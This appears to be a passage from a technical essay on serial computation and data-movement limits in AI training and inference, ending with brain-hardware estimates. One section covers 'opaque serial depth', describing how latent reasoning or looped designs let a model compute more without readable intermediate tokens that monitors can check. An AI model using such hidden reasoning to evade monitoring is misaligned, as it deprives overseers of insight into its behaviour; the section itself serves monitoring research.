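| NVLink speed between all chips | 4×10^29 |
| Both | 5×10^31 |
| Low latency and unlimited network bandwidth | 9×10^31 |

Either improvement alone gives a factor of 5 to 20, but both together give a factor of 2,500. They consider a tenfold cut in latency about the most that technology similar to today's could achieve. Epoch AI adds that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

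Larger batches could help more. DeepSeek researchers had reported that the best batch size grows with roughly the cube root of compute. If so, training on H100s scales efficiently up to 3×10^33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic. A few days before their paper appeared, Zhang and colleagues published a result that implies slower growth, with about the 0.235th power of compute under Chinchilla scaling. Epoch AI calculated that this result raises the threshold from 2×10^28 to about 3×10^30 FLOP. The second version of *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (November 13, 2024) gives rounded limits of 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP in its summary. Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, a post about the study by Zhang and colleagues, also recommends larger batches as the practical answer to the latency limit.

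This exponent changes the estimate far more than any hardware upgrade that looks feasible. The later measurements support growth with the amount of data, but they come from models thousands of times smaller than the ones in question.

Developers could also make models wider and shallower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce performance, and they inferred their rule for depth from models that other researchers had trained for another purpose. Training on fewer tokens would also reduce the number of serial steps, but the model would be worse for the same amount of compute.

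Money and electricity may limit training runs before falling utilization does. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP, so a single site could run short of power at about the size where utilization starts to fall.

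### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

These limits apply to training on existing text, which a transformer processes all at once. In reinforcement learning, a language model must first generate the example itself, one token after another, and the trainer can score it only at the end.

An attempt at a task that generates 32,768 tokens at 10 milliseconds each takes nearly five and a half minutes. If every update waits for new attempts, about 24,000 updates fit in three months, or about 550 if the task is a four-hour programming job. Running more attempts in parallel gives a larger batch, but no attempt finishes sooner. The trainer can start new attempts before the last update is complete, but those attempts then come from older weights.

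Large batches suit reinforcement learning. McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to be larger in complex reinforcement learning tasks, because the outcomes are partly random and it is hard to tell which actions led to success. The Dota program learned from batches of over a million time steps, with tens of thousands of games running at once. Batches this large allow a lot of parallel work per update, but they don't show how many updates a model needs to learn tasks that take hours.

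*Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, an online essay, considers a more extreme change, in which the best training method needs millions or billions of updates on tiny batches. A run might then be able to use only a few dozen or a few hundred GPUs, however large the data center. The essay puts the probability of this scenario below 25%. In its example, one company has a chip that finishes an update in 1 millisecond, while a GPU takes 50 milliseconds. A run that takes the company half a year would take its competitors 25 years, even if they owned far more FLOP/s in total.

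The factor of 50 is an assumption. As support, the essay cites marketing material from Cerebras about a program that solves linear equations. Each round took 28 microseconds on the Cerebras chip and about 2,000 on a cluster, which is a speedup of about 70, not the "more than 200" that the essay states. The comparison also didn't measure training.

### Synchronizing rarely between sites

Ordinary data parallelism exchanges gradients at every update, which is hard to do between distant data centers. Two sites that each hold a copy of a 180-billion-parameter model would have to send each other 360 gigabytes per update. If an update takes five seconds, that is 72 gigabytes per second in each direction. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that splitting a run among ten sites could still appeal to a developer that can't find 10 gigawatts of power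 in one place.

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) reduces the traffic by exchanging results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for H updates. The sites then average how far their weights have moved, treat that average as a gradient, and use it to make one update to a shared set of weights. All sites continue training from the shared weights. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, so with H = 100 the two sites would need 0.72 gigabytes per second on average.

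That traffic still arrives in bursts. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, lowers peak traffic by dividing the weights into fragments and synchronizing them at different times. The sites keep training while a fragment is being sent.

The sites no longer share their progress at every update, which can make the model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared the methods on a small language model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

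| Method | Perplexity, 2 workers | Perplexity, 4 workers | Data sent, 2 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every update | 34.13 | 34.12 | 200,000 GB |
| DiLoCo, every 128 updates | 35.35 | 33.33 | 94 GB |
| DiLoCo, every 512 updates | 36.37 | 35.99 | 24 GB |

The loss in quality is at most 7%, and with four workers and 128 updates between exchanges, DiLoCo did slightly better than the standard method. It did worse with two workers, so differences of a few percent may be chance. Exchanging data every 128 updates should cut traffic 128-fold, but the figures in the table give a reduction of about 2,100-fold, so the standard method probably sent data more than once per update.

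Larger models seem to lose less performance when trained with DiLoCo. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), DiLoCo worked better as models grew and in some settings beat ordinary data parallelism. *MuLoCo*, by Thérien, Huang and colleagues, cites the same study as showing that DiLoCo's performance falls as the number of workers rises, which it calls the method's biggest problem. Training across a few large sites should therefore lose less performance than training across many small ones. *DiLoCoX* (2025) adapts the approach to models with more than 100 billion parameters on slow networks.

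DiLoCo keeps long-distance delays out of most updates. A signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometers of fiber, which is longer than an entire update at the latency limit Epoch AI calculated. The latency limit inside each site remains, because the site still makes its updates one after another.

The newest version of DiLoCo addresses delays from broken or slow chips, any one of which can hold up all the others in ordinary training. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research divides the chips into independent groups called learners. A central program collects fragments of the weights from whichever learners are ready, gives more influence to those that have processed more tokens, and sends back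 the result. Learners never wait for one another, and one that falls behind catches up when it receives the next fragments.

The team simulated failures to estimate goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group that stops at each failure | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group that continues without the failed chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
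| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

At 2.4 million chips, the 16 learners get more than twice as much useful work out of the hardware as the better single group. The team reports that the resulting models perform about as well on both text and images as models trained the standard way. Its actual training runs used only thousands of chips, with failures and batch sizes scaled to imitate a larger cluster. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, says tight synchronization still works well for today's leading models and presents the method as preparation for larger ones.

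## Running a model: speed of one stream against total output

A trained language model processes all the tokens of a prompt together but generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so generating it requires another pass through every layer.

The number of serial steps in an answer is therefore the number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens. A 100-layer model takes 500,000 serial steps to produce a 5,000-token answer, counting any reasoning it writes first. A typical layer contains four matrix multiplications that must happen in order, two for attention and two after it, so the answer requires 2 million matrix multiplications in sequence.

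Processing a prompt also uses the hardware more fully than generating text. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that an H100 uses about a sixth of its arithmetic speed when Llama 3 70B generates text, but probably half or more when the model processes a prompt. Input tokens should then cost about a third as much as output tokens, which Erdil says matches OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

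### The fastest a single stream can go

Suppose a model has 10^11 bytes of active weights, the ones it uses for each token, and a chip reads its memory at 3.35 TB/s, as an H100 does. Reading the weights takes 30 milliseconds, so the chip can write at most 33.5 tokens per second for one user. If the weights are two-byte numbers, the arithmetic for one token is about 10^11 FLOP, which takes only 0.1 milliseconds at 10^15 FLOP/s. (An H100 holds just 80 gigabytes, so a real system would need at least two.)

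Splitting each layer's weights over several chips shortens the reading time, since each chip reads only its share. But the chips then have to exchange partial results before the next layer can start. If the messages take 10 microseconds per layer, a 100-layer model spends a millisecond on them for every token:

time per token = 30 milliseconds / number of chips + 1 millisecond

No number of chips can push this stream past 1,000 tokens per second.

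Erdil's simplest model is less favorable because messages take longer with more chips. The chips add up their partial results four times per layer by passing them around rings whose size grows with the square root of the number of chips. At 1 microsecond per hop, the 1 millisecond in the formula becomes 0.8 milliseconds × (√chips − 1).

| Chips | Tokens per second, 10 microseconds per layer | Tokens per second, Erdil's simple model |
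|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| 8 | 211 | 193 |
| 18 | 376 | 235 |
| 100 | 770 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 971 | 41 |

In the last column, the stream is fastest on about 18 chips, and adding more chips slows it down. The figures for 100 and 1,000 chips are probably too low, because a large cluster would combine results in a tree instead of a ring.

Erdil's full model adds fixed delays of about 4 microseconds to start a multiplication on an H100 and 6.8 microseconds to start an exchange of results. With four of each per layer, 100 layers take at least 4.3 milliseconds per token, which limits the stream to about 230 tokens per second. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, gives a delay of 30 microseconds for another way of exchanging results on H100s, even when the message is a single byte. Network bandwidth becomes the main limit only for messages larger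 than about 10 megabytes, and fast generation doesn't need messages that large.

Better memory therefore helps one stream less than the first calculation suggests. In Erdil's simple model, top speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth raises it by about 26%. Extra layers slow a model down more than extra width does. If larger models keep the usual proportions, the time per token grows with roughly the square root of the number of parameters. Google's best measured times for its PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger ones, close to the measured times.

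Arithmetic speed has even less effect on the speed of a single stream. An H100 does about ten times as many FLOP/s as a V100, but Erdil calculates that the fastest possible stream from Llama 3 70B sped up by only 45%, from 105 tokens per second on V100s to 152 on H100s.

### Serving many users at once

The chip that takes 30 milliseconds to read its weights can use them for many users before reading them again. This is the batching described in the section on locality, with one token from each stream in the batch. The table is for a single chip with enough memory, rented at Erdil's price of $2 an hour, and accounts only for reading weights and doing arithmetic.

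| Streams | Tokens per second, each stream | Tokens per second, total | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5 | 33.5 | $17 |
| 30 | 33.5 | 1,005 | $0.55 |
| 300 | 33 | 10,000 | $0.06 |
| 600 | 17 | 10,000 | $0.06 |

Up to about 300 streams, adding another doesn't slow the others down. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the model's weights from memory, so every stream slows down.

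Dividing the chip's 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^11 FLOP per token also gives 10,000 tokens per second. This estimate is correct for the total output of a busy chip, but 300 times too high for the speed at which one user receives an answer.

Real services gain less from batching, partly because of attention. The model keeps a key-value cache in memory, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a stream, and reads the whole cache again for each new token. The streams share the weights, but each has its own cache. Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, which has 244 gigabytes of weights. After a prompt of 100,000 tokens, its cache is 36 gigabytes per stream, so with more than about seven streams the chips read more cache than weights. With 64 streams they would read 2,548 gigabytes to generate 64 tokens, or 40 gigabytes per token, compared with 280 for a single stream. Batching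 then cuts the reading per token sevenfold instead of 64-fold. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about a sixth of that size per token, which requires more arithmetic.

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a measurement on Nvidia A800 chips in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the unit cost by a factor of 2.6. It would have fallen by a factor of 6 if the extra requests had added nothing to the total cost.

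A provider can also make streams faster by spending more. Splitting a matrix multiplication in half along all three of its dimensions takes eight times as many chips, and each chip gets blocks a quarter of the size. Each token would then arrive in a quarter of the time for twice the cost, and the provider could repeat this indefinitely if messages between chips took no time. In practice the last gains in speed are very expensive. By Erdil's estimates, Llama 3.1 405B can write 61 tokens per second in each of 58 streams on 8 H100s, for $1.31 per million tokens. Its maximum of 122 tokens per second takes 48 H100s for a single stream and costs almost $220 per million. A provider could probably add a few streams without losing much speed, so the second 61 tokens per second would cost less than this suggests, but still many times as much as the first.

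To reproduce the speeds that providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with about the cube of the speed. A customer would then pay about eight times as much per token for tokens that arrive twice as fast.

### Getting several tokens from one pass

Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through the large model. A much smaller model drafts the next few tokens, one after another. The large model then checks the whole draft in a single pass, processing the tokens in parallel as it would a prompt. The program accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on the probabilities the two models assigned to it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft, picks a replacement token and starts a new draft from there. The rule for accepting and replacing tokens ensures that the output has exactly the same probability distribution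 as text generated by the large model alone.

If each token has a chance a of passing the check and the draft contains g tokens, Erdil gives the average yield as

tokens per round = (1 − a^g) / (1 − a)

Erdil's tests with Llama models found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9. The table uses 0.8 and assumes that the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one.

| Tokens drafted | Tokens gained per round | Speed compared with the large model alone |
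|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.9× |
| 7 | 4.0 | 2.3× |
| 20 | 4.9 | 1.6× |

A round can't yield more than five tokens on average at this acceptance rate, and drafting takes time, which makes long drafts wasteful. In Erdil's full model, speculative decoding raises Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost per token, and Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95. The large model does the arithmetic for every drafted token, including those it rejects. This adds little time when the chips' arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but more when the batch is large enough to keep them busy.

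A model can also have extra outputs that guess several future tokens in the same pass, with no separate draft model. If the program samples each guess independently, the guesses may not fit together, and it could mix "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles". The program can treat the guesses as a draft and check them in the same way.

Diffusion language models go further, because they revise all the tokens of an answer at every step. With 32 steps, a 100-layer model would produce 1,000 tokens in 3,200 layer steps instead of 100,000. If it recomputes every token at each step, it also does 32 times as much arithmetic. On the chip from the earlier example, the user would get the answer in 3.2 seconds, instead of 30 when the tokens are written one by one. But this uses all of the chip's arithmetic capacity, leaving none for other users. The chip's total output is about 310 tokens per second,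 compared with 10,000 when it writes tokens one by one for each user in a large batch.

The shorter chain may also limit which problems the model can solve. Liu and colleagues showed that, under the assumptions of the theorem described earlier, extra diffusion steps don't let a model solve inherently serial problems.

### Measured speeds in 2025 and 2026

If the weights fit in on-chip memory, reading them takes almost no time. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX system has 256 of the Groq 3 chips described earlier, with 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory in total. If all the chips read at once, they could read all the two-byte weights of a 31-billion-parameter model in a few microseconds at most.

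NVIDIA reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second for a model of that size, Gemma 4 31B, after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. That is 291 microseconds per token, or about 1.5 seconds for 5,000 tokens. Reading the weights would account for at most about 1% of that time, and most of the rest probably goes on messages and other fixed delays. NVIDIA reduces the time spent on messages by scheduling every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips don't have to coordinate their use of links while the program runs. Each chip also sends every small piece of a result as soon as it is ready.

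The other systems built for speed are wafer-scale processors. Cerebras published a test of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, in May 2025. A year later, VentureBeat (2026) reported Cerebras's result for Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. CoreWeave (2026), which rents out graphics processors, published speeds for the same model at eleven providers. Cerebras also lists speeds for some leading closed models on a separate page. The vLLM project, which develops an open-source program for running language models, reports a result for DeepSeek V3.2.

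| Model | Year | System or provider | Tokens per second, one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | Cerebras | 2,522 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 1,038 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | Microsoft Azure | 54 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | Cerebras | 981 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | CoreWeave | 205 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | Slowest of the eleven providers | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2026 | DigitalOcean, using vLLM | 230 |
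| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | Google | 181 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 2026 | | About 60 |

The same model can run more than 40 times faster at one provider than at another. Some of the difference comes from hardware, but providers can also lower their costs by putting more users in each batch, which slows each stream. Tests that compare providers this way measure the speed one user sees, not how many users a system can serve at that speed, so a fast system may produce fewer total tokens per dollar than a slow one.

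Nearly all of these figures come from Artificial Analysis, but companies chose which ones to publish. Cerebras claims to be 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest GPU cloud on Kimi K2.6, which implies about 146 tokens per second for that rival. CoreWeave's chart from the same month shows its own service at 205 tokens per second, which would make Cerebras 4.8 times as fast as CoreWeave.

The result for DeepSeek V3.2 is close to the ceiling of 215 tokens per second that Erdil calculated for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s with speculative decoding. This comparison is only a rough check, because the newer model handles attention differently and the chips may not be H100s. The record for Llama 4 Maverick on GPUs shows that newer hardware and software can greatly exceed the speeds Erdil predicted for older models.

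Liu and colleagues argue that future progress depends partly on hardware that runs sequential computations quickly and moves little data, such as Cerebras's wafer-scale system. Whether such hardware is worth its cost depends on how much a long chain of reasoning can achieve that a large number of short ones can't.

### One long chain or many short ones

A user can have a model generate 16,000 tokens as one long chain of reasoning or as eight attempts of 2,000 tokens each. At 33.5 tokens per second for each stream, the long chain takes eight minutes, while the eight attempts take one minute if they run in parallel. The short attempts are also cheaper to run on an otherwise idle chip, because the chip reads the weights 2,000 times instead of 16,000.

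Parallel attempts work well when a single attempt has a fair chance of success and a correct answer is easy to recognize. If each independent attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of eight succeeds 94% of the time. Without a way to check answers, the program usually takes a majority vote, which fails if most attempts make the same mistake. Eight attempts are also no better than one if 2,000 tokens are too few to solve the problem.

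Experiments comparing serial and parallel reasoning at equal numbers of tokens have produced conflicting results. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on three reasoning benchmarks. Serial attempts, each building on the previous ones, were more accurate than a vote among independent parallel attempts in 95.6% of the configurations, by up to 46.7%.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the opposite with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Several parallel chains of thought gave about 22% higher accuracy than prompting a model to continue after it would have stopped, and 47% higher than forcing it to think for a set length. Extending a chain sometimes lowered accuracy, because the model overthought the problem. The two results aren't necessarily in conflict, since going back over a finished attempt may use extra serial steps better than continuing one past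 the point where the model would have stopped.

The evidence favors serial computation more clearly for tasks with many dependent steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested whether models can carry out a long procedure over many turns. With Gemma 3 12B, voting among several direct answers helped only slightly and did much worse than letting the model reason with the same number of tokens. The paper contrasts this result with earlier work that found voting highly competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions.

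In such tasks, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 13% of the time. Most full attempts are then wrong, so a vote on the final result is unreliable unless the wrong answers all differ.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt with reasoning to eight attempts without it on programming tasks. A program chose among the eight by running public tests, which are a fairly good way to identify correct code.

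| Benchmark | More accurate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | Nearly equal (0.2 points apart) | Eight attempts 2.3 times faster |
| HumanEval+ | Reasoning, by 1.3 points | Reasoning 1.64 times faster |
| LiveCodeBench | Eight attempts, by 1.3 points | Similar |

This comparison measured time and energy, which matter more than token count to someone paying for the hardware, but it didn't hold the number of tokens fixed. All the accuracy gaps are small. Parallel attempts therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for a longer chain when writing programs that come with tests, but they are a poor substitute in long procedures, where each step has to start from the right result.

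### How much a model can compute without writing it down

People can also check what a model is doing at each token of its written reasoning, so researchers who want to monitor AI systems care how many serial steps a model can take between one readable token and the next.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable step, such as a written token. An ordinary transformer can take 500,000 layer steps to write an answer, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass.

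Serial depth is measured in elementary operations on at most two numbers rather than in layers, because "layer" has no fixed definition. Strictly, the depth is the smallest that any circuit of reasonable size could achieve for the same function. Finding that minimum is usually impractical, so the figures here are upper limits calculated from the network's actual design. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger figure.

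Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

depth = layers × (4 × log2 width + log2 text length + 17)

Width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, a width of 12,288 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 9,000. That is more than six times the 1,400 rounds of addition estimated earlier for a chain of a hundred neurons.

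Some designs would increase the depth far more than adding layers does. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of choosing a token. A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times. The table shows both designs applied to this example.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning, any length | 9,000 |
| Looped transformer, two loops per token | 18,000 |
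| Latent reasoning, 5,000 steps | 45 million |
| Text diffusion, if people can read the intermediate text | 9,000 |
| Unreadable memory that the model keeps between tasks | No fixed limit |

The results depend heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model learned to produce them from material that people can understand, and if developers haven't added new kinds of output or directly trained the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. This definition lets researchers calculate the depth before training begins. But it doesn't account for later changes to the text, so reasoning that becomes garbled during reinforcement learning still counts as readable. A low depth limits how much serial thinking a model can hide in one pass, but it doesn't guarantee that people can follow what the model writes.

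The number of steps is also an imperfect guide to the amount of thinking. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a flaw in their definition, because it comes from calculations with many serial steps but very few operations. A trained model may also use far fewer serial steps than the upper limit set by its design.

The depth of open models has grown slowly, and no open model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper design could have contributed but say the cause is unclear.

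A deeper pass also slows down a stream. If the 100-layer model ran each token through its layers twice, the time for messages would double and its maximum speed would fall from 1,000 to 500 tokens per second. Looping therefore saves time only if the model then needs fewer than half as many tokens. Each hidden step in latent reasoning, however, takes about as long as writing a token, so developers have no reason to avoid it on grounds of speed.

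## Hardware estimates for human-level AI and what they assume

Most people who have estimated the hardware needed for human-level AI started from the brain because they had no such system to measure. They asked what hardware a computer would need to perform the same tasks as the brain, which could be much less than it would need to simulate every neuron.

Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second and about 10^14 bytes of memory, one for each synapse. He based the processing figure on a comparison between the retina and computer programs that detect edges and movement, which he scaled up to the whole brain. Ray Kurzweil's best-known figure is 10^16 calculations per second. Both knew that the hardware would also need the right software. Carlsmith notes that Moravec thought the pace of AI progress depended on computing power, while Kurzweil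 devoted a chapter to the software problem. But neither estimate covers how many operations must run in sequence or how fast data must move.

### Carlsmith's methods

Carlsmith relies most on the "mechanistic method", which estimates how much arithmetic would reproduce the work of neurons and synapses. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, this comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

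In his 2020 report "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?", Joe Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10%. He spoke to more than 30 experts but warns that those experts may have leaned toward low numbers.

He gives less weight to estimates that scale up from programs that already do the job of one part of the brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex computes, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. He also uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how many bits it can erase per second. This limit on the brain's total work is the same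 whether the operations happen all at once or one after another.

Among Carlsmith's methods, only the communication method starts from the movement of data, using the amount of information sent within the brain as evidence of how much computing the brain does. He says these estimates may well prove informative, but he hasn't vetted them and discusses them mostly to encourage further work.

His other estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth, so his figure of 10^15 FLOP/s covers only arithmetic. One H100 can run at that speed, but if the program also had to store one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, it would need 1,250 H100s.

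### Training time in Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's estimates fed into the biological anchors framework of his colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020), which asks when developers could afford to train a transformative AI system. For a neural network about as powerful as a brain, the framework multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per sample × number of samples

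A subjective second is the amount of experience a person takes in during one second. Cotra calls the number of seconds per sample the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience the network needs before the trainer can tell whether a change made it better or worse, which could be a second for predicting words or years for learning to run a research project.

The time in this formula is an amount of data, not clock time. For example, suppose two training runs each make 10,000 updates to a network that uses 10^15 FLOP per subjective second and processes experience a thousand times faster than a person. In both runs, each update has to wait for new samples.

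| | One-second samples | One-year samples |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 3×10^13 | 10^6 |
| Training FLOP | 3×10^28 | 3×10^28 |
| Time to generate one sample | 1 millisecond | 9 hours |
| Shortest time for 10,000 updates | 10 seconds | 10 years |

The two runs use the same number of FLOP. With enough chips, the left-hand run could finish quickly, although exchanging results would take far longer than the 10 seconds in the table. The other run would take ten years on any number of chips, because the events within each year of experience have to happen in order. It would take even longer if the network had to wait for people or physical experiments, which don't speed up with the hardware.

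Another of Cotra's anchors is the computation in a human lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^24 FLOP in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP in under three hours at full speed. But a network that had to process those years of experience in order would take more than 11 days, even at a thousand times human speed.

### Counting traversed edges

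AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, proposed measuring the brain in a unit of communication instead. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses traversed edges per second, the score on a supercomputer benchmark called Graph500. The benchmark builds a large random graph, starts at one node, and visits all its neighbors, then all their neighbors, until it has reached every node it can. The score is the number of edges (links between nodes) in the graph divided by the time taken.

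AI Impacts argues that communication is probably a bottleneck for the brain, because it is a bottleneck for other large computers and the brain spends a lot of energy and space on it. Communication is also easier to count than computation, because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages and nobody knows how many operations a neuron performs.

Each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge, so the brain's score is the number of synapses multiplied by how often each one carries a spike:

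| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.8×10^14 | 3.2×10^14 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 2 |
| TEPS | 0.18×10^14 | 6.4×10^14 |

Most of the 36-fold range comes from the firing rate. The firing-rate figures are averages over neurons, because researchers haven't measured how often synapses carry spikes. If neurons with many synapses fire less than others, the true value is lower than the estimate.

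The comparison also assumes that following a link is as demanding as delivering a spike, and that the benchmark's graph is similar enough to the brain's network. The largest benchmark graph at the time had about 2×10^12 nodes, twenty times as many as the brain has neurons. But each node had only 32 links on average, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts considers the number of links more important than the number of nodes, and the brain has 5 to 9 times as many links. The benchmark's random wiring should make its links harder to follow than the brain's, many of which are short.

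In 2015 Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had the highest recorded score in traversed edges per second (TEPS), at 2.3×10^13. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015) estimated that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

Scores have since risen about 17-fold. NVIDIA reports 4.1×10^14 TEPS on 8,192 H100s, which put that cluster first on the November 2025 Graph500 list. Japan's Fugaku led an earlier list with half that score on a graph four times as large.

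| | TEPS | Links in the graph | Time to search it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 2.4×10^13 | 3.5×10^13 | 1.5 seconds |
| Fugaku | 2.0×10^14 | 1.4×10^14 | 0.7 seconds |
| 8,192 H100s | 4.1×10^14 | 3.5×10^13 | 0.09 seconds |
| Human brain | 0.18–6.4×10^14 | 1.8–3.2×10^14 | |

The record is therefore 23 times the lowest estimate for the brain and about two thirds of the highest. Prices have fallen much less than AI Impacts expected. In 2015 a billion TEPS cost $0.26 an hour, so matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. The group guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost of matching the brain down to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. At $2 an hour per H100, the record cluster costs $0.04 an hour for each billion TEPS, and matching the brain would still cost $700 to $26,000 an hour. The price fell by a factor of about 6.5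 in ten years, whereas the predicted rate would have reduced it by a factor of more than 300. A record-setting cluster may not be the cheapest way to buy TEPS, but it would have to cost far more per TEPS than the cheapest option to account for the gap.

Grace also compared the forecast, which counted communication, with older ones that counted operations. Moravec's estimate implied that hardware to match the brain already cost less than $100 an hour in 2015, and Kurzweil's implied that it would fall below that price by about 2019. The forecast based on communication gave a later date than either.

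#### What TEPS leaves out

TEPS measures throughput, not how many rounds of communication a machine can complete in a second. In a graph with 32 links per node, a search can reach about 10^12 nodes in eight rounds. The H100 cluster searched its graph in 0.09 seconds, or roughly 10 milliseconds per round. A brain simulation with a shortest delay of one millisecond needs a thousand rounds per second, each with far less data to send, so fixed delays between machines matter more. Fast search programs can also skip many of the links to nodes they have already reached, even though those links still count toward the score, while a simulator can't skip spikes that way.

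Even so, TEPS seems to predict simulation speed better than FLOP/s does. The TEPS record works out to 5×10^10 edges per second per H100. In the cortical microcircuit tests described earlier, an RTX 4090 delivered about 3.6×10^9 spikes through synapses per second, about a fourteenth of that rate. This is only a rough check because the chips differ, but a prediction from the V100's FLOP/s rating was thousands of times too high for the same network.

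One way to apply Carlsmith's communication method would be to convert TEPS into FLOP/s. Fugaku's peak of 4×10^17 FLOP/s is about 2,000 FLOP for every edge it traverses, and at that ratio the brain's TEPS would correspond to between 4×10^16 and 10^18 FLOP/s. The H100 cluster can do about 20,000 FLOP per edge, which would make the estimate ten times higher. Because the result depends on how engineers balanced computation and communication in each machine, it is weak evidence about the brain.

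### Byrnes and Cannell on serial algorithms

All of these estimates use how the brain works as a guide. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a fast chip may be able to use algorithms that evolution couldn't. For example, neurons are too slow to run an image-recognition algorithm with 1,000 serial steps, even if it needs far fewer operations in total.

Byrnes uses the sine function to show how more serial steps can replace memory and the traffic to and from it. A programmer who must calculate a sine within two clock cycles has to store the answers in an enormous table. With ten cycles, the program can first reduce the angle to a single turn of the circle, so a much smaller table is enough. With 200 cycles, it can calculate the answer without a table. A human-level AI might make the same trade by running on a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one beside it. Byrnes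 doesn't claim to know that algorithms that can do this exist for vision or reasoning, and he finds it plausible that 1,000 steps in a row aren't much use for recognizing images.

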